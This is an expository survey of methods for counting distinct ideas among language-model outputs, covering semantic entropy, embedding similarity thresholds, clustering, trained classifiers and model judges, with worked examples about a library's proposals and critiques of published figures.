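One-way entailment causes the most predictable failures. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method split the answers into two groups and marked a correct answer as a probable confabulation. The same one-way entailment holds from the library's Thursday proposal to the general proposal for later evenings.

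Relaxing the test removes this problem but can make the grouping depend on the order of the answers. In an experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That rule would merge the Thursday proposal with the other five and give the 6, 2, 1, 1 grouping. But "stay open until nine on Fridays" also entails the general proposal, so Thursdays and Fridays would each match "extend the evening hours" without matching each other. The two would end up in one group only if the general proposal came first.

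Longer answers are less likely to pass the strict test, because one unmatched claim is enough to fail it. If two plans for the library each contain five claims, and each claim has an independent 90 per cent chance of a match, the plans count as the same only 59 per cent of the time. Truncation can cause the opposite error. In some of its runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total. That is enough for short factual answers, but two long proposals that differ only after their first paragraph would look identical.

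Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to long texts by splitting them into individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extract 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. They used questions instead of regenerating each sentence because a new sentence might cover the person's family where the old one covered a profession. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. They scored each claim by averaging the entropy over its six questions. This score detected false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

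*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler version for single claims. It labels each of 25 fresh outputs by whether it entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, then takes the entropy over the three labels. This entropy can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. Both versions measure how consistent a model's outputs are about one claim, not how many different proposals they contain. In the three-label version, two outputs with quite different content get the same label if both are neutral towards the claim.

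Small changes in wording can also cause the classifier to separate answers that a person would group together. McCabe and colleagues point out that such errors raise the estimated entropy. If the classifier failed to match "Keep the doors open past dinner" with the other proposals for later evenings, the library's groups would be 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy would rise from 1.36 to 1.61, the same value as for five equally common answers.

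Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases from each collection, and it was right 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and about 95 per cent on CoQA. High accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a correct grouping. If mistakes were independent, a classifier with 92.7 per cent accuracy would get all 17 of the library comparisons right only 28 per cent of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the hard pairs, so this figure is only a rough guide. Accuracy also depends on the sampling temperature. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61 per cent in a sample of 100. The best temperature for detecting errors was 0.5. Raising the temperature to get a more varied list may therefore make the count of distinct answers less reliable.

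These small errors make the grouping depend on the order of the answers. Let A be "Extend the evening hours", B "Extend the evening hours, above all on Thursdays", and C "Stay open until nine on Thursdays". Suppose the classifier is slightly lenient and matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

- If A comes first, B joins it. The program then compares C only with A, finds no match and starts a second group. The result is two groups and an entropy of 0.64.
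- If B comes first, A and C both match it. The result is one group and an entropy of 0.

Starting with C also gives two groups, so four of the six possible orders give two groups and the other two give one. The order of the outputs is an accident of sampling and carries no information about the proposals. *HEDGE* (2025), which works on answers to questions about images, avoids this dependence on order by using the chain rule, with a filter to stop contradictory answers from merging. A, B and C then always form one group. However, this method requires more comparisons and allows the same drift as with the closing times.

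### A comparison with human groupings

McCabe and colleagues tested the grouping itself on questions like a chooser's. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions that ask for one answer but have several correct ones, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 as a collection called POTATO ("Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries"). GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

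The table compares automatic groupings with that person's, for the questions on which the person found more than one meaning. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the program and the person both mark "same" or both mark "different". The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only pairs marked "same". It is the geometric mean of the share of the program's matches that the person also made and the share of the person's matches that the program also made. Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. All three have a maximum of 1. The embedding methods link outputs whose cosine distance is within a fixed radius.

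| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

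Entailment leads on two of the measures and embeddings on the third, all by small margins. On these questions, the more elaborate two-way entailment test has no clear advantage over measuring embedding distances with a well-chosen radius. But it doesn't require choosing a radius. At a radius of 0.15, the embedding method's mutual information falls to 0.27, and nobody would know in advance which radius suits a new kind of prompt. A variant of the embedding method that sets its own density threshold scored only 0.52.

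Even the best method's judgments differed from the annotator's on about one pair in seven. Without a second annotator, we can't tell how much of that is error and how much is reasonable disagreement. The comparison between the two entailment models is also confounded, because GPT-4o-mini was given the question and DeBERTa was not. POTATO answers are mostly names of things, which are among the easiest answers to judge as the same or different. Strict entailment should do worse on long outputs that partly overlap, such as responses to a request for ways to raise attendance.

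### When spread is not a sign of error

Using semantic entropy to detect errors assumes that a model whose answers vary in meaning is probably wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, reject this assumption for questions with several good answers. Their example is "What is a date?". A fruit, a calendar day and a romantic meeting are all good answers, so a model that gives all three has high semantic entropy even though it made no mistakes. A second model whose answers are equally varied but partly nonsense has the same entropy. A third could give the same nonsensical answer almost every time and have an entropy near zero.

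Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the probability of an adequate response instead, which they call PROBAR. A judge, either a person or a classifier, marks each sampled output as adequate or not, and PROBAR is the share marked adequate. In tests of OPT models on ambiguous questions, unambiguous questions and next-word prediction, PROBAR predicted correctness better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. For 50 of the ambiguous questions, Ilia and Aziz grouped the answers by hand, and semantic entropy computed from these groups still did worse than PROBAR computed with an automatic judge. Better grouping would therefore not have closed the gap, which came from the premise behind semantic entropy.

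The evidence comes from old models and short answers, and PROBAR is no more reliable than its judge, which somebody has to build and check for each task. Ilia and Aziz still consider semantic entropy suitable where correct answers can differ only in wording, as with most of the trivia questions in the original experiments.

The same entropy can be a bad sign for one set of outputs and a good sign for another. If ten answers to "In what year did the library open?" fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, each naming a different year, the entropy is 1.36, the same as for the ten library proposals. Only one year can be right, so at least five of the answers are false, and more if the largest group is wrong. But all ten proposals can be sound, because opening later doesn't make a story hour a bad idea. Lower entropy would be desirable for the year question but not for the proposals, where it would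 mean more repetition.

High entropy doesn't guarantee a good list. Replacing four of the five proposals for later evenings with four different absurd ones raises the entropy from 1.36 to 2.16 but lowers the adequate share from ten in ten to six in ten. Ilia and Aziz suggest reading the two numbers together. High entropy with a high adequate share may indicate that a model covers the range of good answers, while high entropy with a low share may indicate that it lacks the relevant knowledge. It makes sense for the librarian to discard the absurd proposals before counting, since the remaining six contain the same five answers as the original ten.

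## Grouping by embedding distance

Testing for entailment means running a classifier on pairs of outputs. An embedding model instead runs once on each output and returns a vector. Outputs can then be compared by arithmetic on their vectors, which is fast enough for thousands of outputs. But the arithmetic only measures how close two outputs are, not whether one implies the other, and closeness depends on what the model's developers trained it to place close together.

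### From text to vector

An embedding model is usually a neural network of the same general kind as a language model. It splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding words, and reduces these to one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, turned each of the marketing ideas they collected into 1,024 numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

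cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

Developers train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a passage that answers it. Training adjusts the network so that the vectors of matching texts move closer together and those of mismatched texts move apart. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training, which mainly serves matching and retrieval, emphasises shared topics and themes. A search for "should libraries open late?" should return arguments on both sides, so a good retrieval model can place "open later" near "do not open later", even though the two proposals are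 opposites.

### From similarities to groups

Suppose that an embedding model gives five of the library's proposals the following similarities. The numbers are invented.

| | Evenings | Thursdays | Homework club | Story hour | Late fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the evening hours | 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Stay open until nine on Thursdays | 0.84 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Open a homework club in the afternoon | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
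| Start a story hour for children | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Abolish late fines | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1 |

The simplest method sets a threshold, say 0.70, and links every pair whose similarity reaches it. This links evenings with Thursdays, Thursdays with the homework club, and the homework club with the story hour. As with the closing times, the links don't determine the groups, because evenings and the story hour are linked only through the other two proposals.

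Linkage clustering starts with every output in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no two meet a similarity threshold. Its variants differ in how they measure the similarity of two groups. Single linkage uses the similarity of the most similar pair of outputs with one from each group, complete linkage uses that of the least similar such pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

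At a threshold of 0.70, all three variants merge evenings with Thursdays and then the homework club with the story hour. The four similarities between these two groups are 0.66, 0.52, 0.72 and 0.55. Single linkage uses the highest, 0.72, and merges the groups. Complete linkage uses the lowest, 0.52, and average linkage uses the mean, 0.61, so both keep the groups separate. The table gives the number of groups at this and other thresholds.

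| Threshold | Single linkage | Average linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same five proposals can therefore count as anywhere from two to five answers. Single linkage is the chain rule from the closing-time example, and it drifts in the same way. Complete linkage prevents drift by requiring every pair in a group to reach the threshold, but it can separate close neighbours. At a threshold of 0.70, it puts Thursdays and the homework club in different groups even though their similarity is 0.72.

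Density clustering forms groups from crowded regions instead. DBSCAN, a widely used method, needs a radius and a minimum number of outputs. An output with at least that many outputs within the radius, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another form a group, other outputs within the radius of a core point join its group, and the rest are labeled noise. With a similarity of 0.70 as the radius and a minimum of three, Thursdays and the homework club are core points, evenings and the story hour join them, and late fines are noise. With a minimum of four, no proposal is a core point, so all five are noise.

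HDBSCAN, a later version, replaces the fixed radius with a range of radii and keeps the groups that persist over much of that range. The user sets a minimum group size instead, which must be at least two. Three of the five answers in the library's full list occur only once, so HDBSCAN could at best report two groups and three noise points. Setting noise points aside may suit an analyst who wants to ignore stray measurements, but a librarian would lose the homework club and the abolition of late fines, perhaps the most useful items on the list, unless the software counted each noise point as its own group.

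### Two hundred ideas out of four thousand

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) applied a similarity threshold to thousands of research ideas, which they generated expecting to find a few good ones. For each of seven topics, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas about new ways of prompting language models. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. They then computed embeddings with a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5 per cent) were not duplicates. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, and the running total of new ideas levelled off.

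Si and colleagues chose 0.8 after inspecting pairs by hand, and they print three ideas with their nearest neighbours:

- At 0.81, "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both split a question into ever smaller parts, ask the model how confident it is about each part, and combine the results. Most readers would call this one idea.
- At 0.77, two methods share the name "Quantum Superposition". One collects answers and confidence scores from several imagined experts, while the other weights different interpretations of the question and narrows them down with further prompts.
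- At 0.70, one method widens or narrows a confidence interval to suit the question, and the other records how the model's confidence changes as it works through the question. These look like two ideas.

The quantum pair would also count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.75, and none of the three pairs would at 0.85. Raising the threshold can only remove matches, so under this rule the number of surviving ideas either rises or stays the same. The size of any increase depends on how many ideas have a similarity just above 0.8 to their closest earlier neighbour, and we can't tell that from three pairs.

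The three pairs also fit poorly with the headline figure. If 95 per cent of the ideas have a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier idea, at most 5 per cent can have a nearest neighbour below 0.8. Si and colleagues describe the three printed ideas as randomly sampled, but two of them have a nearest neighbour below 0.8, which would happen in fewer than one in a hundred random draws of three from such a pool. Perhaps the examples came from a smaller pool, or from a topic with much less repetition than average.

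The rule itself may have removed too much, because it compares each idea with all earlier ones, including those already rejected. If the five library proposals are taken in the order of the matrix, with a threshold of 0.70, the rule rejects Thursdays for resembling evenings, the homework club for resembling Thursdays, and the story hour for resembling the homework club. Only evenings and late fines survive, although the story hour's similarity is just 0.52 to evenings and 0.40 to late fines. If the model had proposed the story hour first, three proposals would have survived. Such chains of rejections could occur many times in a pool of 4,000 ideas.

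The share of ideas counted as unique also depends on the size of the pool. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) repeated the procedure with 500 ideas per topic and kept 138 of them, or 28 per cent. If the two runs are comparable, the other 3,500 ideas in the original run added only about 62 unique ones. This supports the finding that generating more ideas brought rapidly diminishing returns, but it also means the 5 per cent figure is specific to a pool of 4,000 ideas rather than a general property of the model.

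### Thresholds do not carry over

No threshold suits every embedding model and every kind of text. *CREDENCE* (2026), which looks for repeated claims, uses a threshold of 0.92 with the embedding model BGE-large. It notes that at 0.80, a person's birth year and the year their reign began can count as the same claim. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (2026) used another model on ordinary sentences from book chapters and found that a threshold of 0.80 removed nothing and 0.50 removed about a fifth of the sentences. It recommends 0.70 but calls this a compromise, since passages about a single idea needed a lower threshold than passages about several.

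The choice of threshold can also change how large an effect looks. *HindSight* (2026) scored generated research ideas by whether they matched real papers that appeared later, and compared a system that could search the literature with one that could not. At a similarity threshold of 0.93, nearly every idea matched a real paper, and the system with literature search had an average score 1.1 times the other's. At 0.965, its average was 3.8 times the other's.

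Convention is therefore a weak reason for choosing a threshold. *GSM-SEM* (2026) filters its dataset at 0.85 because earlier work treats that value as a standard cutoff for near-duplicates. The same cutoff would remove none of the book sentences and match almost every idea in *HindSight*.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) takes a sounder approach by measuring how often pairs at each similarity really are duplicates. Each of its 128,408 pairs combined a programming problem from a test with a text from a model's training data. Below a similarity of about 0.35, less than 1 per cent were duplicates. The rate then rose almost steadily, and the paper suggests a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. A librarian could do the same on a small scale by labelling a few dozen pairs from her own lists. She would still make some errors, because cosine similarity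 is only a modest guide to whether two responses to one prompt share an idea (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

### Fruit, kettlebells and jump ropes

No threshold can group ideas correctly when two versions of the same idea have a lower similarity than two different ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared ideas for fitness products from people and from language models. One human idea was to eat more fruit and vegetables every day to strengthen the body. Another was to eat plenty of fruit every day, especially apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. Their similarity was 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Any threshold low enough to merge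 the two fruit ideas would also merge the kettlebell with the jump rope.

An embedding measure exaggerates how much more diverse human ideas are than a model's. It overestimates the variety of human ideas because people express one idea in many ways, and it underestimates the variety of a model's ideas because a model tends to describe different ideas in the same way.

To avoid this, Deng and colleagues categorised each idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it serves and the form of the product. By this measure, 99 people with ten ideas each covered 208 combinations of categories, while 99 sessions with GPT-4o covered 89. Embedding measures ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but they made the standardised gap between people and the unaided model roughly two to three times as large. Earlier studies that relied on embeddings may therefore have correctly identified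 the more diverse group but overstated the difference.

The categories are not a neutral standard either. Deng and colleagues measure the distance between two ideas by the number of dimensions, from zero to three, on which their categories differ. The kettlebell and the jump rope would probably differ on only one, strength against endurance, since both are smart equipment and both track progress. The average pair from the unaided model differed on about two, so this pair is fairly similar by the categories too. They are two products to a manufacturer, but an investor who wants to diversify might see them as one investment in exercise equipment with sensors. The factor of two to three therefore shows how far two measures disagree, and it would equal the error in the embeddings only if the categories were exactly right.

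The same bias may have affected the count of 200 research ideas. Every idea in that pool came from one model, concerned one topic and followed one template, with the same headings, such as the problem, existing methods and motivation. These shared features raise the embedding similarity between ideas that differ in substance.

### What people judge to be similar

Qiu and colleagues compared embedding similarity with human judgment on pairs of responses to the same open-ended request, the kind of responses a chooser also has to compare. Their 90 pairs came from a collection based on real chatbot conversations and covered a wide range of embedding similarity, but not the most extreme values. In some pairs, they changed headings, bullet points, openings or closings while trying to keep the content the same.

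Eight annotators took part, and three of them rated each pair. In the first round they rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later they rated the same pairs twice more, once for meaning (what the responses say) and once for form (how they are written). These are the rank correlations with the ratings of meaning:

| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of the whole responses | 0.417 |
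| ROUGE-L (longest word sequence in common) | 0.525 |
| BLEU (word sequences in common) | 0.538 |
| Sentence-level matching with the same embedding model | 0.606 |

Sentence-level matching pairs the sentences of each response with sentences of the other, in both directions. Since it uses the same embedding model, its better result suggests that reducing a whole response to a single vector loses much of the information about its meaning. For example, two responses in the study explained what a linear graph is, a set of points connected in a row. One said that the two end points have one connection each, while the other said that every point has two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts that response's own example. The pair's embedding similarity was 0.852, but the annotators gave it an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning.

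Simple word overlap also did better than whole-response embeddings, whereas the embeddings did better when crowdworkers deliberately rephrased their answers. With only 90 pairs, none of these figures is precise. A rough 95 per cent interval for the 0.417 runs from about 0.2 to about 0.6, and Qiu and colleagues describe the result for sentence-level matching only as numerically higher.

The ratings were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 for form and only 0.329 for meaning. The annotators seem to have applied different standards consistently rather than rated carelessly. They gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks with two identical responses, and they repeated their own rating of meaning exactly in 19 of 24 cases. But their ratings of meaning correlated weakly with one another. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, even a perfect measure would therefore correlate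 with the average of three ratings at only about 0.84. Against that ceiling, a correlation of 0.606 is fairly good and 0.417 is still weak.

Among pairs equally similar in meaning, people rated those more alike in form as more similar overall (a partial correlation of 0.326). Meaning had a stronger association with overall ratings, with a partial correlation of 0.714 when form was held constant. Whether both responses used lists was the best predictor of how similar people judged their form to be. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with judged similarity in form (0.140). This is an advantage when counting distinct proposals, because putting a proposal in bullet points doesn't make it a new one. Anyone who checks a measure of semantic diversity against people's ratings should ask them about similarity in meaning, because ratings of overall similarity also depend on layout.

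### Averaging whole sets

Researchers lose more information when they average the embeddings in each set and compare only the averages. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, a benchmark for scientific ideas, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how little this comparison can detect. For each of 100 research topics, they replaced a growing share of a set of papers with other papers on the same topic, then compared the new set's average embedding with the original's. The overlap in the table is the number of papers in both sets divided by the number in either.

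| Share of papers replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the averages | 1.00 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.933 | 0.908 | 0.884 |
| Overlap of the sets | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.000 |

The similarity was still 0.884 when none of the original papers remained. Sets from different topics had a similarity of only 0.206, so the average identifies the topic.

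The arithmetic of averaging explains most of this. Suppose that any two papers on a topic have a similarity of s, and that two sets of n papers have none in common. The similarity of their averages is then

s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.4 and n = 10, this comes to 0.4/0.46, or 0.87. Averaging preserves what the papers share and cancels out most of what distinguishes them, and this effect is stronger for larger sets. Two lists of ten proposals for the library could therefore have nearly the same average embedding even if they share no proposals.

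Comparing individual vectors can reveal differences that averages hide. Mo and colleagues had two sets of papers for each topic, one they had curated and one a model had found by searching. The sets' average vectors had a similarity of 0.868, although the sets hardly overlapped. The researchers then measured what share of each paper's nearest neighbours came from the other set. The share was 0.331, compared with 0.519 when they split one topic's papers at random, so the two sets occupied partly different regions of the embedding space.

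### Where embeddings are good enough

The main argument for embeddings is that they take much less computation than entailment tests. Four thousand ideas form almost eight million pairs, so testing every pair for entailment in both directions would take about 16 million classifier runs, while embedding the ideas takes 4,000 model runs. The similarities are also repeatable, because the same model gives the same text practically the same vector each time. They don't depend on the order of the outputs, though some methods of grouping the outputs do.

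*Creativity Benchmark* shows what this makes possible. Bhat and colleagues asked 16 models, the newest from 2025, for ten responses to each of 300 marketing prompts, which makes 48,000 responses. They measured a model's diversity on a prompt as the average cosine distance over all pairs of its ten responses:

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

With N = 10, there are 45 pairs per prompt and 216,000 comparisons within models alone. The benchmark's quality ratings come from 11,012 comparisons made by 678 marketing professionals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most diverse, while Grok 3 and two Llama models tended to produce repetitive responses. Responses from different models were also further apart when the prompt asked for "wild ideas" than when it asked only for ideas.

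Embeddings are most dependable for contrasts like the one between the two prompts. The same models wrote both sets of responses under the same 50-word limit, so habits of style affect both sets about equally. Embeddings are less dependable for ranking different models, because a model with a uniform style would look repetitive even if its proposals differed. They are least dependable for comparing people with models, for the reason the fruit and the kettlebell illustrate.

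Small differences in average similarity are not very informative, even when they are statistically significant. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) ranked ways of prompting GPT-4 for product ideas by average similarity, with values such as 0.359 for a prompt from its "Creative AI" strategy and 0.432 for one that included information about cosine similarity. With pools of 1,000 ideas, a difference of about 0.01 was statistically significant, and the paper urges caution in interpreting such results. The librarian could not tell from a difference that small whether she would find another proposal on the list.

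Embeddings can also reduce the number of pairs that a slower method has to compare. Software could discard all pairs with a similarity below a low threshold, such as 0.5, and run an entailment test only on the rest. This would avoid most of the tests if most pairs were far apart, but few of them if nearly all pairs were above the threshold, as could happen with responses to one prompt. It would also still miss the match between the two fruit ideas, whose similarity is 0.37.

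## Grouping by trained classifiers and language-model judges

Someone choosing among proposals wants to know whether a second is worth reading after the first. Entailment and embedding distance don't measure this directly, but two other methods can come closer. A classifier can learn from pairs of outputs that people have marked as the same or different, or a large language model can sort the outputs according to a written definition of sameness.

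### A classifier trained on people's verdicts

For *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of outputs from a range of models for functional equivalence. Two outputs are functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. They used 1,000 of the pairs to fine-tune a version of DeBERTa, the family of classifiers that semantic entropy uses for entailment, to label two outputs "same" or "different". On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, well above word-overlap scores such as BLEU and two OpenAI models fine-tuned on the same data.

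Its accuracy on those 100 pairs is 79 per cent in the main text but 71 per cent in an appendix. The first figure is probably right, because only it fits the F1 score of 0.811 given in both places. F1 equals 2T / (2T + E), where T is the number of matches the classifier gets right and E is its total number of errors. An accuracy of 79 per cent means 21 errors, and with 45 correct matches F1 is then 90/111, or 0.811. An accuracy of 71 per cent means 29 errors, and no whole number of correct matches then gives 0.811. With only 100 pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 86 per cent. The appendix also suggests that Zhang and colleagues chose the classifier's cut-off on these same pairs, which would slightly inflate the result.

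The program groups a candidate set one output at a time, as in the closing-time example, comparing each output with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. Distinct-k is the number of classes among k outputs. It is unrelated to distinct-n, which counts runs of words. If the classifier made no mistakes, distinct-10 for the library's list would be 5 or 4, depending on whether the people who marked the training pairs would have treated the Thursday proposal as a repetition.

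### Counts for the models of 2024

Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a riddle, an African capital or the best car to buy. They added 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, which GPT-4o had selected as allowing varied answers. For each prompt, they drew ten independent outputs from each of twenty models at a temperature of 1. The table gives the average distinct-10 for seven of the models, from the paper and the NoveltyBench website's leaderboard.

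| Model | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 4.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 6.66 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 7.74 |

For all twenty models, the website's figure is exactly 1.00 higher than the paper's. Neither source explains the difference, but it would arise if one calculation numbered the classes from zero. The ranking stays the same, but the headline result changes. Twelve of the twenty models give fewer than three distinct answers in ten by the paper's figures, and only three do by the website's.

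A later run doesn't resolve the discrepancy between the paper and the website. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.28 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, close to the paper's 5.24, but 2.95 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, about halfway between the paper's 2.49 and the website's 3.49.

Either way, the larger models mostly repeated themselves more than the smaller ones in the same family, and they repeated themselves more than people did. Zhang and colleagues print five of GPT-4o's answers about the best car to get in 2023, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars.

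These low counts describe independent samples, not the full range of answers a model can give. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the diversity of the eight people. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model in advance to be original, helped only a little.

The models in the table are now outdated, but some later open models also produce repetitive outputs. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) applied the same classifier to three Qwen3 models and one DeepSeek model, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Across 100 prompts with fifteen outputs each, 26 to 38 per cent of the outputs counted as distinct, or about four to six in fifteen. The temperature was 0.6 rather than 1, so these figures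 are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Xu and Zhang also made the models reason in fourteen other languages while still answering in English. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the share of answers that the classifier counted as distinct rose from 28.6 to 36.0 per cent on average, while the average cosine similarity of its answers only fell from 0.873 to 0.847. The rise is roughly one more distinct answer in fifteen, which can't be worked out from the change in similarity.

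### What classifier errors do to a count of ten

A count of classes depends on many comparisons, so errors that seem tolerable for a single pair can change the count substantially. Suppose a classifier groups ten paraphrases of one idea and misses a true match 20 per cent of the time, with each error independent of the others. The first output starts a class, and the second has a 20 per cent chance of starting another. Once there are two classes, a new output starts a third only if the classifier misses both matches, which has a 4 per cent chance. The count therefore tends to rise early and then slow. After ten outputs it averages 2.04, although the correct count is 1.

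Now suppose that the ten outputs contain ten different ideas, and that the classifier wrongly matches 20 per cent of the pairs it compares. A new output gets its own class only if the classifier doesn't match it to any existing class. The chance of that is 80 per cent with one existing class, 33 per cent with five and 13 per cent with nine. The number of classes averages 5.49 and is correct, at 10, in about one list in 23,000.

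Both results follow from one formula. Let a be the rate of missed matches in the first case, and 1 minus the rate of false matches in the second. When there are K classes, the next output starts a new one with probability a^K. With Pₙ(K) for the probability of K classes after n outputs:

Pₙ₊₁(K) = Pₙ(K) · (1 − a^K) + Pₙ(K − 1) · a^(K − 1)

| Error rate | Average count for ten paraphrases of one idea | Average count for ten different ideas |
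|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Errors raise low counts and lower high ones, so models look more alike than they are. At an error rate of 20 per cent, a list with ten times as many ideas as another gets a count only 2.7 times as high.

The 20 per cent rate is in line with the accuracy test, although Zhang and colleagues don't say how the 21 errors divide between missed and false matches. An even split would mean missing about 19 per cent of true matches and falsely matching about 24 per cent of different pairs. But with a false-match rate of 20 per cent, even ten completely different answers would be counted as only 5.5 distinct answers on average, and the smallest Llama model averaged 6.74, or 7.74 on the website. False matches among its outputs must therefore be rarer than an even split implies, or concentrated on the same few outputs instead of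 occurring independently. The table indicates the direction and possible size of the distortion, but it isn't suitable for correcting published counts.

The number of classes also depends on the grouping rule. Xu and Zhang describe comparing each output with every earlier output, rather than with just one from each class. With the same 20 per cent error rates, ten paraphrases are then sorted into 1.25 classes on average, and ten different ideas into 4.46. More comparisons create more chances of a match, true or false, so two teams using different rules could run the same classifier on the same outputs and report different counts.

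### Judges that sort a whole set

Training a classifier requires labelled pairs, and changing the definition of sameness requires new labels. With a language-model judge, a researcher can change the definition by rewriting the prompt. The judge can also process the whole set at once. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 this way to study approach-level diversity, the variation in method among correct solutions to a mathematical problem. The judge receives the problem and up to eight solutions, sorts the solutions into groups, and returns a short name for each group, a one- or two-sentence description of its central idea, and the numbers of its solutions.

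A judge that assigns every output to exactly one group can't violate transitivity, because it never gives separate verdicts on pairs. The problem of the closing times remains, because the judge still has to choose a cutoff between groups, and readers can't tell from the finished groups that the cutoff was arbitrary.

For larger sets, Lee and colleagues split the solutions into batches of at most eight and have the judge sort each batch into groups. They then have the judge sort one representative from each group, and move every solution to its representative's final group. Sorting 64 solutions this way takes nine requests, while judging every pair would take 2,016. Sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems costs about $7. But one bad decision about a representative misplaces its whole group.

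The prompt also tells the judge to merge when it is unsure. In early trials, the judge often separated solutions that differed only in notation or in an added step to verify the answer. Lee and colleagues therefore listed differences that don't count, such as variable names and the order of steps, and told the judge to review every pair of groups before finishing. These instructions keep rewordings from inflating the count, at the risk of hiding small but real differences.

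*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language-model judge's verdicts can also change between runs, or when items are added or reordered. One safeguard for pairs is to ask twice, swapping the order of the outputs, and to accept a match only if the judge finds one both times. If each verdict is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, this lowers the false-match rate from 20 to 4 per cent but raises the missed-match rate from 20 to 36 per cent. When each output is compared with one member per class, ten different ideas then form 8.5 classes on average instead of 5.5, and ten paraphrases form 2.6 instead of 2.0. Asking twice does not help if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

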